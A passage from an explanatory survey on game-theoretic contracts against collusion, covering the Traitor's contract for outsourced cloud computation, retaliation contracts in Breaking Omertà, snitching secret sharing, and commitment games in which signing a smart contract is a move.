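| Anything else | (−103, 23) | (−103, 82) | (−103, 23) |

The ringleader does best by sending the agreed wrong answer in every column, although after a report its payoff is only 1 higher than if it sent the correct answer. Even a ringleader sure that the follower has reported sends the wrong answer, because losing the job deposit and the bribe costs slightly less than forfeiting the collusion deposit.

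Knowing this, the follower would report and give the correct private answer, which earns it 22, compared with 13 for staying silent and −37 for reporting with a wrong answer. Refusing to join earns only 4, so it would join if asked. The ringleader would get −43 from proposing and gets 4 from saying nothing, so it makes no proposal. Both providers do the work, the payoffs return to (4, 4), and the client never pays the reward, though it must be able to.

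The ringleader gains 3 if the follower stays silent and loses 47 if the follower reports. A ringleader who is unsure which will happen therefore benefits from proposing collusion only if it puts the chance of silence above 94 per cent.

### Why larger stakes do not rescue the agreement

If the ringleader keeps to the agreement, the follower gets z + b from reporting and w + b from silence. Reporting is better exactly when z > w, or equivalently d > c + ch. The client's contract already requires this inequality to make honesty the equilibrium when the providers cannot bind themselves, so the Traitor's contract does not require a larger job deposit.

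A follower who reports gets its collusion deposit back and collects the bribe, just as a silent follower does. Raising either sum therefore leaves the gain from reporting at 9, which is how the Traitor's contract escapes the loop. Dong and colleagues conclude that a counter-contract would be pointless, because once the arbiter steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on whether that provider cheated. This conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the collusion agreement depends only on the official answers, when colluders could also write a penalty for reporting into it.

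The proof also has an error. Dong and colleagues require the collusion deposit t to exceed z + d − b, or 56. But a ringleader that expects a report will keep to the agreement only if −d − b is greater than z − t − b, so t must exceed z + d, or 59. The running example narrowly meets this condition. With a deposit of 58, the ringleader would get −42 from the correct answer and −43 from the agreed wrong one, so it would not play the strategy the proof assigns to it.

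This mistake does not change the outcome. If the ringleader switches to the correct answer, the follower still reports, because it gets 25 from reporting and 21 from silence. The ringleader would then end with −42, far below the 4 it gets by not proposing, so it never proposes. The mistake affects only what the ringleader would do after a proposal.

### False reports

A provider might report collusion that does not exist, hoping for the reward. Dong and colleagues treat this as a separate game with no signed collusion agreement. If the other provider is honest, a false reporter does best by sending the correct answer both officially and privately. The arbiter then finds nobody at fault, and the reporter forfeits its 25 and ends with −21, compared with 4 for an honest provider who makes no report. If the reporter sends a wrong official answer to make its report look true, it ends with −36.

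A false reporter does better only if the other provider cheats or fails, in which case the reporter gets 19. But an honest provider who made no report would also get 19, as the only one to deliver a correct answer. A false report therefore never beats staying honest and silent, even if the other provider is likely to fail by accident. The forfeited 25 also covers the arbiter's fee, so the client can sign without strong evidence for the reporter's claim and let the arbiter settle the matter.

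The arbiter judges only the answers, so the contract also rewards a report when two wrong answers match for an innocent reason. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, warn that checking by replication assumes unrelated failures, which is a poor assumption for cloud services that often run the same hardware and software. Suppose a shared fault gives both providers the same wrong answer and one of them notices. That provider would get 19 whether it reported a collusion and privately supplied the correct answer or sent the correct answer officially, so the reward gives it no reason to exploit the fault.

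### Invitations as traps

The follower gets 22 if the other provider invites it to collude and 4 if not, so it would spend up to 18 to obtain an invitation, for instance by hinting that it is willing to cheat. The contract has no clause against this. It treats whoever signs the collusion agreement first as the ringleader, even if the other provider suggested colluding. A provider who would have worked honestly but is persuaded to sign first loses 47. The client has no reason to object, since a reported collusion costs it 10 and an honest job costs it 20.

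In the model, the temptation to set up a collusion in order to report it has no effect, because every provider foresees the report and refuses to sign first. But if some providers are naive, the reward encourages a more sophisticated provider to create the offence it reports. The client would then record the exposure of a collusion that might not have happened without the reward.

A ringleader could also set a trap. If it proposed collusion, waited for the follower to sign and then became the first to report, it would end with 16 and leave the follower with −37. Dong and colleagues protect the follower through the order of signing:

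1. The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the collusion agreement and paid in its deposit.
2. It reports to the client and signs the Traitor's contract.
3. Only then does it sign the collusion agreement.

A ringleader who waits for the follower's signature before reporting is too late, because the follower has already taken the only place. If the ringleader reports earlier, the client turns the follower away. The follower can take this as a warning and refuse to join, which leaves the ringleader with a false report and a payoff of −21.

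The order of signing protects the follower from other losses too. If the follower reported before the ringleader had committed, the ringleader might withdraw and send the correct answer, which would make the follower's report accidentally false. If the follower signed the collusion agreement first and the client then refused to sign, the follower would be bound to the ringleader with no protection from the arbiter.

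### Why only one provider can be forgiven

Dong and colleagues say that forgiving both members of a two-member coalition would be too generous. In the running example, it would also defeat the purpose of the contract. Suppose the client signed a Traitor's contract with each provider, and both sent the agreed wrong answer officially and the correct one privately. The follower would end with 22 and the ringleader with 16. Both would then be better off if one proposed collusion than if they worked honestly, and the client would pay 75 for a job that should have cost 20.

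With one reporter, the providers cannot profit by staging a collusion and sharing the proceeds. Together they receive one fee from the client and pay for the arbiter and one computation, so their payoffs after a report add up to −21, compared with 8 when both are honest. However they split that total, they cannot both end up better off than if they had worked honestly.

### The client's promise to pay

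A follower has to trust that the client will pay after the collusion is exposed. Suppose the client made only a verbal promise. The follower would join the agreement, send the wrong answer and privately supply the correct one. The client could then call the arbiter, keep both job deposits and refuse to pay. The client would gain 55 and the follower would lose 43, so a follower who foresaw this would not report.

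For this reason the client must lock up its 65 before the follower joins the collusion agreement. The arbiter's verdict then determines the payment, and if the client does nothing, the money goes to the reporter at the final deadline. The client has good reason to sign when a report arrives, because it pays only one fee if it signs and the ringleader keeps to the agreement, but pays two fees for honest work if it turns the follower away and the follower refuses to collude.

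These guarantees require a lot of cash. The client already has to lock up 45 for the fees and a possible dispute, and a report raises its total to 110. To report, the follower has to put 25 into the Traitor's contract on top of its job deposit of 40 and collusion deposit of 60. Reporting earns it 9 more than silence, so it would stay silent if tying up the extra 25 cost more than 9. A ringleader who knew that the follower was short of money could also demand a collusion deposit large enough to leave nothing for a report. The size of the collusion deposit can therefore matter, even though it cancels out of the comparison between reporting and silence.

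### When the ringleader can see the report

In 2017, Dong and colleagues ran their smart contracts on the public Ethereum blockchain. At the prices of the time, the Traitor's contract cost about $0.53 in transaction fees, two thirds of it for storing the program. The client's contract cost $0.88 when there was a dispute, and the collusion agreement cost $0.42. They did not test how providers would respond to the incentives.

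Running the Traitor's contract on a public blockchain can undermine it. The model assumes that the ringleader cannot tell whether the follower has reported. But in the published pseudocode, the message that sets up the contract identifies the collusion agreement and the reporter. The ringleader could read this message before choosing its official answer.

With a collusion deposit of 60, the ringleader sends the agreed wrong answer whether or not it sees the report. But the colluders choose the deposit, and 45 is enough to make joint cheating the only sequential equilibrium when nobody can report. With that deposit, a ringleader who sees a report switches to the correct answer, which gives it −29 instead of −43. The follower would then get 12 by reporting and 13 by staying silent, so it stays silent, the ringleader proposes collusion, and the two cheat the client as before. The same happens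 with any deposit between 41 and 46.

Keeping the report secret from the ringleader solves this problem, because the ringleader's answer then cannot depend on the report. The follower does better by reporting than by staying silent, whichever answer the ringleader sends. With the deposit of 45, the follower gets 12 from reporting and 8 from silence if the ringleader sends the correct answer, and 22 from reporting and 13 from silence if the ringleader keeps to the agreement.

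A discrepancy between the pseudocode and the written contract widens the gap. When only the reporter is at fault and its private answer is correct, the written contract refunds its 25, but the pseudocode gives that money to the client. Under the pseudocode, a reporter who expects the ringleader to switch therefore does better to give a wrong private answer, which still gets the 25 refunded. Reporting then earns the follower the collusion deposit minus 37, which exceeds the 13 from silence only if the deposit is above 50. A visible report therefore fails to deter collusion for any deposit between 41 and 50.

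*Earn While You Reveal* (Abadi, 2023) reuses the contracts in a protocol that lets several parties find the entries their private lists have in common. A buyer pays the others for each shared entry. Two participants, called extractors, work out the shared entries and submit them to a smart contract. Like the two cloud providers, they could agree on a false result, for example by declaring one shared entry when there are a hundred.

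Abadi adds a sum X to each extractor's job deposit, and X can go to the other participants if that extractor cheats. A reporter's compensation also rises by X, so the reward for reporting is unchanged, while the other colluder loses X more. Every report brings in the arbiter, who can redo the work on encrypted entries without seeing the participants' private data. In the paper, the condition on the collusion deposit has its inequality reversed, so that t must be less than z + d − b. The security proof assumes that the three contracts work and does not recheck their incentives.

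Abadi also remarks that the original analysis does not need the Traitor's contract to be secret. That is true for the large deposits the analysis assumes, but not for a deposit of 45. The paper offers a way to hide the report. The client puts a blank Traitor's contract on the blockchain in advance and publishes only a sealed version of its address, which the client or the reporter opens when it is time to divide the money. The reporter would also have to pay its 25 from an account the ringleader did not recognise.

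## What happens when colluders can punish betrayal by contract?

The Traitor's contract pays one colluder to report the collusion. Dong and colleagues thought it pointless for the colluders to respond with a new contract of their own, but their argument covers only the money that the client controls. The colluders also have their own deposits locked up, and they can decide in advance what happens to those deposits after a dispute.

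### A penalty for reporting

Suppose the colluders add a clause under which the follower forfeits its collusion deposit if both providers send the agreed wrong answer and the client still calls the arbiter. The client in this model never questions matching answers without a tip-off, so a dispute over them means that somebody reported the collusion. The client's contract records the dispute on the blockchain, so the colluders' program can take the follower's deposit even if the report itself stays secret.

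This calculation uses the payoffs in Dong and colleagues' paper but does not appear there. In the running example, the follower gets 22 by reporting and 13 by staying silent, so any penalty above z − w = 9 makes silence the better choice. If the penalty is the whole deposit of 60, a follower who reports ends with −38. Reporting and then officially sending the correct answer does not help, because it breaks the agreement and leaves the follower with −41. The follower therefore stays silent, and the ringleader expects 7 from proposing and 4 from honest work. As a result, the two cheat the client as they did before the Traitor's contract existed.

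The clause has a weakness because the follower pays for any report, including one by the ringleader. In the model, only the follower can report once both have signed. But if the follower stays silent, the reporter's place is still open, and a ringleader who took it would end with 16, or with 76 if it also received the follower's deposit. Either is better than 7, so a follower who foresaw this would refuse to join.

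The colluders can repair the clause by having the program destroy both deposits after such a dispute. Reporting then leaves the follower with −38 and the ringleader with −44, and joint cheating with no report is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the ringleader gives the correct answer because it expects a report, and the follower reports because it expects the correct answer. But two providers who have just negotiated an agreement can presumably also agree on which equilibrium to play.

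The client could add 52 to the reward, and the colluders could then add 52 to the deposits, so the loop of contracts and counter-contracts starts again.

### Smart collusion

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) examines in general how much money colluders and those trying to stop them must each lock up. The paper uses "smart collusion" to mean collusion by people who know the rules against them and respond with a contract of their own. A retaliation contract is a side contract among colluders that takes deposits when someone reports the collusion.

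Their typical setting is a group that jointly guards something valuable, such as a cryptographic key held in pieces. The members can profit by secretly pooling their pieces. Let m be the number of members who must take part (the paper's t). In the main model every member must. The analysis builds up through three games:

- In the base game, each member chooses to collude or stay honest. If all collude, each gains V; otherwise everybody gets zero. Universal collusion is an equilibrium, and it is also the best outcome for the group.
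- In the whistleblowing game, a designer first takes a deposit D from every member. If the members then collude, some of them come to hold a proof of it, and each of these decides how many reports to file without seeing what the others do. The designer's contract fines every member and pays rewards, both according to the number of reports.
- In the retaliation game, the members also sign a retaliation contract, which can charge or pay each of them according to the number of reports.

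Reports come anonymously from fresh blockchain accounts, so one member can file several without the designer knowing, and the designer can't fine individual reporters. The rewards must also come out of the fines, so the designer never pays out more than it takes in.

The order of commitments matters a great deal:

1. The members learn V, and the designer announces its contract and collects D.
2. The members, who now know the designer's terms, choose a retaliation contract and pay its deposits.
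3. Each member colludes or stays honest.
4. If all have colluded, the members with a proof decide whether to report.
5. Both contracts pay out.

Kelkar and colleagues solve the game backwards to find subgame-perfect equilibria in which nobody randomizes. They first find the reporting patterns that no proof-holder would deviate from, then check whether every member gets at least zero, the payoff from honesty. They count a retaliation contract as defeating the designer if everybody colludes in at least one equilibrium. This test favors the colluders, but it is reasonable when they are free to talk to each other.

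### Why no reward is large enough

The members can defeat any contract the designer can write by writing a retaliation contract of their own. If the designer fines each of the m members a sum S, it can pay a reporter at most mS, and the reporter also pays S. The reporter's net gain is therefore at most (m − 1)S, which cannot exceed (m − 1)D because no fine exceeds the deposit D. So each member puts (m − 1)D into a retaliation contract that destroys every member's deposit in it if even one report arrives. No proof-holder can then gain by reporting, so everybody colludes, nobody reports, and each member gets V and both deposits back.

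With ten colluders and a designer's deposit of 121, a retaliation deposit of 9 × 121 = 1,089 from each is always enough.

Keeping reporters anonymous doesn't help the designer, because the retaliation contract punishes everybody regardless of who reported. Kelkar and colleagues prove that the deposits colluders need would be no smaller if they could see each reporter's identity. A proof that names every colluder doesn't help either, because the argument already holds in the main model, where the designer knows that all the members must have taken part.

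Colluders may be unwilling to trigger a contract that destroys their own money, so they can offer a small payment to any outsider who relays the news of a report. If some colluders hold no proof and so can't report, the contract can instead pay them the forfeited deposits, which gives them a reason to trigger it.

The result assumes that every colluder is rational and makes no mistakes. In the ten-member example, suppose each gains V = 100 from colluding. A single report filed by accident or out of spite costs each of them 1,210, counting both deposits, so joining is not worthwhile if the chance of such a report exceeds about 8 per cent. If all ten hold a proof and each has a 1 per cent chance of filing it in this way, the chance that at least one of a member's nine partners does so is almost 9 per cent. Large retaliation deposits therefore make the group more vulnerable to its least reliable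 member.

### How much the colluders must lock up

No contract is safe against unlimited deposits, so Kelkar and colleagues measure a contract's strength by the largest retaliation deposit that any one colluder must raise to defeat it. The collusion fails if any member can't raise their deposit.

Their best contract pays a member for reporting only if no one else reports. Suppose ten members each gain 100 from colluding, and the designer collects a deposit of 121 from each. If exactly one member reports, that member receives 1,209 of the 1,210 collected. If two or more report, nobody receives anything. In both cases, all ten lose their deposits.

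Suppose each member can put at most 180 into a retaliation contract. Silence is not stable, because a member who reports nets 1,088 from the designer and loses at most 180 to the other colluders, so at least one member will report. If two or more report, every member gains 100 and loses 121. If only one reports, the other nine are each 21 short, or 189 in total, and the contract can take only the reporter's 180 to compensate them. Either way, at least one member ends below zero. That member would do better to stay honest, which prevents the collusion.

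With deposits of 189 each, the colluders can defeat the defence even though one of them files a report. They appoint a member to file it and collect the reward. That member pays 21 to each of the others, who break even, and keeps 999. Larger deposits allow a fairer split, and with about 1,089 each the colluders can make sure nobody claims the reward.

In general, if the designer collects V plus a margin g, and a little more to break ties, the contract withstands retaliation deposits of up to (m − 1)g. The table covers ten colluders with V = 100 and sets the designer's deposit at V + g + 1.

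| Margin g | Designer's deposit D | Retaliation deposit withstood | Ratio to D | Deposit that defeats any contract, (m − 1)D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 909 |
| 20 | 121 | 180 | 1.5 | 1,089 |
| 100 | 201 | 900 | 4.5 | 1,809 |
| 900 | 1,001 | 8,100 | 8.1 | 9,009 |

The abstract of *Breaking Omertà* describes protection against deposits "roughly t times larger" than the designer's. The table shows that this holds only when the designer's deposit is large compared with V. The first 100 of that deposit only offsets what a member gains from colluding, and the amount above it is multiplied by nine. The multiplier is still large for big groups. With 1,000 members, an extra $1,000 from each forces colluders to deposit about $1 million each. With two colluders, as in the cloud example, the multiplier m − 1 is 1, so the designer has no advantage.

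Kelkar and colleagues also show that the designer can't do much better. If only one member holds a proof, retaliation deposits of (m − 1)g defeat every contract whose deposit is V + g, so the one-report contract is optimal. If several members hold a proof, they establish this only for contracts that leave some stable pattern of reporting in which the colluders profit as a group. They also construct a contract outside this class, which pays different sums for 90, 100 and 110 reports so that someone always wants to change the total. It deters collusion in theory because no equilibrium exists without randomizing. They treat such contracts separately and leave the best possible contract as an open problem.

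When m members out of a larger group of n are enough to collude, the one-report contract still withstands (m − 1)g. The deposit that defeats any contract is less certain, because the paper's introduction gives (m − 1)D but the proposition in its appendix proves (n − 1)D. The appendix figure is larger because the designer can also fund the reward from the deposits of members who stayed honest. Those members lose their deposits when others collude, since an anonymous report need not show who took part. A service on these terms would have to pay its members enough to cover that risk.

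### Shared accounts and unknown gains

The one-report contract works only if the reporter can keep the reward. Colluders can prevent that by setting up an account that automatically files a report and splits the reward among them. In the example above, the account would collect 1,209 and pay each member 120.9, nearly all of the 121 fine. Nobody would want to file a second report, since that would cancel the reward. Each member would finish with 99.9, and the group would need no retaliation deposits.

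The remedy is to keep most of the fines from returning to the colluders as a reward. Kelkar and colleagues raise the deposit slightly, to about 132 in this example, and cut the reward to about 320. After a report, the ten members together lose about 1,001, just over the 1,000 they gained by colluding, so they lose overall even if they share the reward. A lone reporter still gains if the retaliation deposit is 180 or less. The designer could also refuse reports from shared accounts, using recent cryptographic methods that prove a single person controls a key.

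The designer also needs to know V. If the designer assumes a gain of 100 and the true gain is 130, a deposit of 121 leaves even the members without a reward 9 ahead, so the members can collude without a retaliation contract. V is easy to bound for a committee that guards a cryptocurrency wallet, because the committee can steal only what the wallet holds. For a notary service whose members might secretly sign conflicting documents, Kelkar and colleagues see no general bound.

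One suggestion is that clients could name the sum they want protected, as they would with insurance. A casino that buys random numbers from a committee, for instance, knows roughly how much it would lose if somebody learned them early. The committee members lock up deposits to match that sum, and a report triggers compensation for the casino. If a client conspired with the committee to inflate the claim, together they would gain nothing, because the payout comes from the committee's own deposits.

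Refunding the owner while still paying the full reward makes the scheme more expensive. If all ten members must collude to empty a wallet worth 1,000, each member's deposit rises from 121 to 221.

### Why ongoing services do better

Colluders get their retaliation deposits back if everybody stays silent, so the cost of a deposit depends on how long the money is locked up. If the cost of capital is 1 per cent a month, a colluder who locks up 1,089 pays about 11 a month to protect a gain of 100. This is worthwhile for a few weeks, but after about nine months the cost exceeds the gain. The colluders cannot release the deposits until it is too late to report.

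Kelkar and colleagues use this to get around their own impossibility result in one setting. Suppose a group of servers runs a permanent signing service and records every request in a public log. A client pays them extra for a signature that they leave out of the log. The client can then prove the collusion by showing a valid signature with no matching log entry. The designer holds the servers' deposits for as long as they remain in business, so the client can report them at any point during that time.

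To keep the client quiet, the servers would have to hold its retaliation deposit for as long as it could report them. If they agreed to return the deposit on a set date, the client could collect it and report the next day. A client who needs one signature is unlikely to lock up money forever to get it. Without that deposit, the servers can't use the retaliation contract to punish the client for reporting, and a designer's deposit slightly above V is enough to deter the collusion, however rich the servers are.

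The argument requires anonymous reports and a client who uses the servers only occasionally. It is weaker when the client buys from the same servers every day, because that client might accept a standing deposit as a cost of business.

### Getting the evidence

All of this requires someone to obtain a proof, which colluders can also try to prevent. For some services, the servers can give the client a result without the data needed to show that it is genuine. If a service hides the client's request even from the servers, the log doesn't reveal which request each entry belongs to, so nobody can show that a particular request is missing. Kelkar and colleagues prove that reporting is impossible for such services unless they give up some privacy.

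In secret sharing, a dealer splits a secret among several shareholders so that any m of them can reconstruct it and fewer than m learn nothing. If m shareholders collude by pooling their shares early, the dealer cannot detect it. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024), Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues designed a scheme in which any early reconstruction gives at least one participant a proof against another. A smart contract holds the shareholders' deposits, checks the proof, and confiscates the deposit of anyone proved guilty. Even the dealer and all the other shareholders together cannot frame an honest shareholder.

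If the dealer signs each share, a signed share found with someone else is evidence of a leak, but a colluder can remove the signature before passing on the share. Colluders can also learn what they want about the secret without seeing each other's shares by using multiparty computation, a family of protocols that compute a result from several people's private inputs without revealing them.

Dziembowski and colleagues block this by making reconstruction depend on a huge number of hash computations, which scramble data in a fixed way. One machine can do these quickly, but the scheme assumes that a group cannot do them at a useful speed inside a multiparty protocol. Someone therefore has to handle the data directly, and that person obtains the proof.

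Colluders might instead give their shares to a trusted program that uses the shares for them. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme so that it still produces a proof when colluders can rely on a third party such as a smart contract. According to Kelkar and colleagues, that model accounts for only one form of retaliation. A proof deters nobody if its holder would lose more by using it than by staying silent, so better evidence does not change the contest over deposits.

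### Colluders who trust one another

Retaliation contracts substitute for trust, so colluders who already trust each other may not need them. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) compares the work of Kelkar and colleagues with two designs from papers that Gong co-wrote. The first paper, *More is Merrier in Collusion Mitigation* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022), covers privacy services that depend on several servers not colluding. The second (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) covers secret sharing in which each shareholder can check that its share is valid.

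Both designs allow for some malicious participants, who may act against their own interests, while Kelkar and colleagues assume that everyone is rational. If the rational participants act individually and the number of malicious ones is limited, rewards and fines can deter collusion. But both designs also consider what Gong calls a strong coalition, whose members trust and never harm each other.

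A designer can achieve much less against a strong coalition, whose members won't betray each other for any reward. By contrast, a retaliation contract deters betrayal only up to the size of the deposit, so a colluder will still betray the others for a large enough reward. Gong finds that the mechanisms can only limit the size of a strong coalition, and only when the secret is exclusive, meaning that it is worth less to each person the more people know it. Advance knowledge of a large share purchase is exclusive because every additional buyer moves the price. Kelkar and colleagues can protect secrets of any kind, but only because they assume that colluders would betray each other if the penalty were small enough.

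The extreme case is a single owner who secretly controls m of the shareholders. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this case from their scheme because such an owner can reconstruct the secret alone and has no partner who could report it.

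## What changes when signing a contract is itself a move in the game?

Kelkar and colleagues fix in advance who signs a contract and when. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach put these decisions into the game tree. In their model, a player can have a contract move before the original game, where they choose which of their own later actions to give up. Everyone who moves afterwards sees the choice.

### The expanded tree

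Each permitted choice is a cut. A cut must treat every point in an information set alike. It must also leave the player at least one action wherever they might have to move, so that the game can always reach an ending. The other players care only about which actions remain possible, so the model counts programs as the same cut if they leave the same actions available.

A contract move adds a new root to the game tree, where the signing player chooses among copies of the original game. There is one copy for each permitted cut, without the actions that the cut removes. Backward induction then solves the expanded tree in the usual way.

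Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give a small example. Player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1 or keep it. If player 2 keeps it, player 1 can do nothing or start a nuclear war. The coin is worth 1 to whoever ends up with it. The paper sets the payoff from war at minus infinity, but −100 for each player is enough for the example.

Without contracts, player 1 would let the matter drop, since a payoff of 0 is better than −100. Player 2 knows this and keeps the coin. If player 1 has a contract move, player 1 can choose from three permitted cuts, because player 1 has one decision with two actions and must keep at least one.

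| Player 1 gives up | If player 2 keeps the coin | If player 2 gives the coin | Player 2's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Keep | (0, 1) |
| War | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Keep | (0, 1) |
| Letting the matter drop | (−100, −100) | (1, 0) | Give | (1, 0) |

At the new root, player 1 compares the three results and gives up the option of letting the matter drop. War is then player 1's only remaining action, so the threat of war, which was empty in the original game, becomes credible. Player 1 gets the coin without a war.

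The contract must be irrevocable even if both players ask to cancel it. If player 2 kept the coin, both would want to cancel, just as the players in the trust game would want to cancel a clause that sends a deposit to charity. If the enforcer would let them, the threat would be empty again.

### From one contract to two

A single contract move gives the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy before the others respond. A contract that leaves the signer one action at each of their information sets commits them to a complete strategy. Leaving more actions open gains the signer nothing, because the others can work out which of them the signer will take, and the signer could have committed to that one directly. Choosing the best contract is therefore the same as choosing the best strategy to commit to.

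With two contract moves, the order of expanding them matters. The second signer's move expands first, producing a separate copy of the game for each cut the second signer could make. The first signer then cuts this larger tree and can give up different actions in different copies. In effect, the first signer publishes a rule of the form "If you sign this, I will do that." Economists and control theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

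As Landis and Schwartzbach point out, the first signer's program can specify a particular contract and check whether the second signer has deployed exactly that contract. It therefore doesn't need to analyze every program the second signer might write.

A longer version of the trust game shows the difference between one contract and two. Player 1 can stay out, which gives payoffs of (1, 1), or trust player 2. If trusted, player 2 can divide the proceeds equally, for (2, 2), divide them in player 1's favor, for (2.5, 1.5), or keep everything. If player 2 keeps everything, player 1 can accept the loss, for (0, 3), or sue. A lawsuit costs player 1 a further 1 and leaves player 2 with nothing, for (−1, 0).

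| Who can sign a contract | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | (1, 1) |
| Player 1 only | (2, 2) |
| Player 2 only | (2, 2) |
| Both, player 2 first | (2, 2) |
| Both, player 1 first | (2.5, 1.5) |

Without contracts, player 1 stays out, because player 2 would keep everything and player 1 would not sue. If only player 1 can sign a contract, she uses it to give up the option of accepting the loss. Player 2 then expects 0 from keeping everything and 2 from dividing equally, so he divides equally. Player 1 still can't get the generous division, because player 2 makes the last choice on that branch and prefers the 2 he gets from an equal division to the 1.5 he gets from a generous one.

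If player 2 can also sign a contract, but only after player 1, player 1 can demand more. Player 1 signs a contract to stay out unless player 2 signs one that rules out every division except the generous one. Player 2 gets 1.5 by complying and 1 by refusing, so player 2 complies. Being able to sign leaves player 2 half a unit worse off here, because player 1 can insist that player 2 do so.

### What the first signer can force

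The expanded tree quickly becomes too large to draw in full. A player with 20 decisions and two actions at each has three ways to cut each decision, which gives about 3.5 billion cuts in all. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found an algorithm that doesn't need the expanded tree when there are two contracts and every player sees all earlier moves. It works up the original tree and records at each point the inducible region, which is the set of endings the first signer can bring about from there. The first signer then picks their favourite ending from the region at the root.

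The algorithm relies on a threat step. The first signer can make the second signer accept an ending if the first signer could otherwise bring about one that the second signer likes less. In the two-player version that Landis and Schwartzbach restate, there are three rules:

- At an ending, the set contains only that ending.
- Where the second signer moves, an ending from one branch stays in the set only if the set from the other branch contains something worse for the second signer. The first signer uses the worse ending to punish a turn the wrong way.
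- Where the first signer moves, the sets from both branches combine. The first signer can also add any ending further down the tree that the second signer prefers to the worst ending in the combined set, including endings that an earlier step threw out.

Here is the algorithm applied to the five endings of the longer trust game, with player 1 signing first:

1. At the choice between divisions, player 2 moves. The equal division stays, because the generous one is worse for player 2 and can serve as a threat. The generous division drops out, because nothing on the other branch is worse for player 2. The set is {(2, 2)}.
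2. At the choice between accepting the loss and suing, player 1 moves and can bring about either, so the set is {(0, 3), (−1, 0)}.
3. At the choice between dividing and keeping, player 2 moves. The equal division stays, because player 1 can threaten to sue. Keeping without a lawsuit also stays, since 3 is more than the 2 that player 2 gets on the other branch. The lawsuit drops out. The set is {(2, 2), (0, 3)}.
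4. At the root, player 1 moves. Staying out joins the set and gives player 2 only 1, so player 1 can use it as a threat to obtain any ending that gives player 2 more than 1. This brings back the generous division.

The final set contains every ending except the lawsuit, and player 1 likes the generous division best.

In a two-player game without ties, these rules reduce to a simple test. The second signer's security level is the most they could secure if the first signer cared only about hurting them. The inducible region consists of all the endings that give the second signer at least that much. In the longer trust game, player 2's security level is 1, because player 1 can always stay out. In the coin game, if player 1 signs first, player 2's security level is 0, because player 2 can always avoid war by giving up the coin.

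### Who gains from signing first

Giving a player a contract move before everyone else's never hurts that player, because they can sign an empty contract that gives up nothing. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach make this argument for any number of players. With two players, signing first is also at least as good as signing second. If player 2 signs first, player 2 ends with at least their security level. Player 1 could therefore have forced the same outcome by signing first, and may have had a better option.

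When one player signs a contract, others may lose. In the coin game, whoever signs first gets the coin. If player 1 signs first, player 2 loses the coin. If player 2 signs first and gives up the option of handing the coin over, player 1 has nothing to gain from a contract that leads to war.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe a larger transfer in a model of traders who use a decentralized currency exchange. They compare the businesses that can process a trade to vendors along a boardwalk, all selling identical popsicles that cost them nothing. A buyer gains 1 minus the price from a popsicle, and loses a fixed share of that gain with each further vendor they walk to. If that share is 10 per cent and there are no contracts, the first vendor can charge 0.1, which leaves the buyer with 0.9.

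With contracts, the first vendor can take the whole surplus of 1. Its contract gives popsicles away if any rival commits to a price below 1, so a rival who refuses to raise its price sells nothing. If the rivals comply, the buyer faces a price of 1 everywhere and loses nothing by committing to pay it to the first vendor. The rivals earn zero whether or not they comply, and the buyer gets zero whether or not it commits, so the result depends on how indifferent players behave. The first vendor could break their indifference by giving up a little of its gain. Landis and Schwartzbach do not think anyone could carry out the attack on the blockchains of 2024, partly because programs there could use only a limited set of instructions.

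### Collusion without deposits

The popsicle vendors set their prices without seeing each other's. The first vendor's contract still responds to the others' prices, because a contract can respond to a public contract that determines a hidden move, even though it cannot respond to the hidden move itself.

In Dong and colleagues' model, the two cloud providers need collusion deposits to overturn the client's contract. With the same payoffs, contract moves let them cheat together without those deposits. Suppose each provider can put a program in charge of submitting its answer. Provider 1 signs first, and its program sends the agreed wrong answer if provider 2 has committed to sending it too, and the correct answer otherwise. Provider 2 gets 10 by committing to the wrong answer and at most 4 by refusing, so both providers cheat and each gets 10.

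One contract would not be enough. If only one provider committed to the wrong answer, the other would betray it and collect 19, leaving the committed provider with −40. Provider 2 also could not commit by itself to matching provider 1's answer, because provider 2's information set is the same whatever provider 1 sends.

The providers do not need to sign in any particular order either. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) study players who commit simultaneously. Each submits a reaction function, which lists what the player will do for every combination of the others' actions. A coordinating program then looks for actions consistent with all the reaction functions and carries them out. A player's reaction in this model depends on the others' actions, whereas in Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model the first signer's contract depends on the others'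 contracts.

Suppose each provider submits a list that gives the agreed wrong answer if the other provider gives it, and the correct answer otherwise. These lists are consistent with two outcomes: both providers are honest, or both cheat. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of lists by the consistent outcome they like best, which here is joint cheating. Neither provider can do better by submitting a different list. The lists are also safe in the paper's sense, because whatever the other provider does, each gets at least 4, the payoff it could guarantee by always being honest.

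Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose such commitments as a remedy for free-riding, for example when several people would benefit from an investment that none would make alone. The client's contract works by making each provider free-ride on the other's dishonesty, so a remedy for free-riding also helps the providers cheat the client.

### How hard it is to find the best contract

Even the cloud example produces a large expanded tree. Each provider chooses among three kinds of answer, so provider 2 has seven possible cuts. Provider 1, signing first, can respond to each of them with any of seven cuts of its own, so it has 7⁷, or 823,543, possible contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach ask when it is possible to avoid searching them all. For players who do not randomize, the table gives their results and the earlier ones they build on. The tree has m points, of which ℓ are endings.

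| Contracts | Do players see all earlier moves? | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Time proportional to m |
| One or two | Yes | Time proportional to m × ℓ |
| Three | Yes | In NP, conjectured NP-complete |
| No limit | Yes | PSPACE-hard |
| One | No | NP-complete |
| k | No | Hard for the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy |

The two-contract algorithm visits each point once and handles sets of at most ℓ endings there, so it takes time m × ℓ. To allow for players without contracts, it also keeps a second set at each point, containing the endings that the two signers could reach by acting together.

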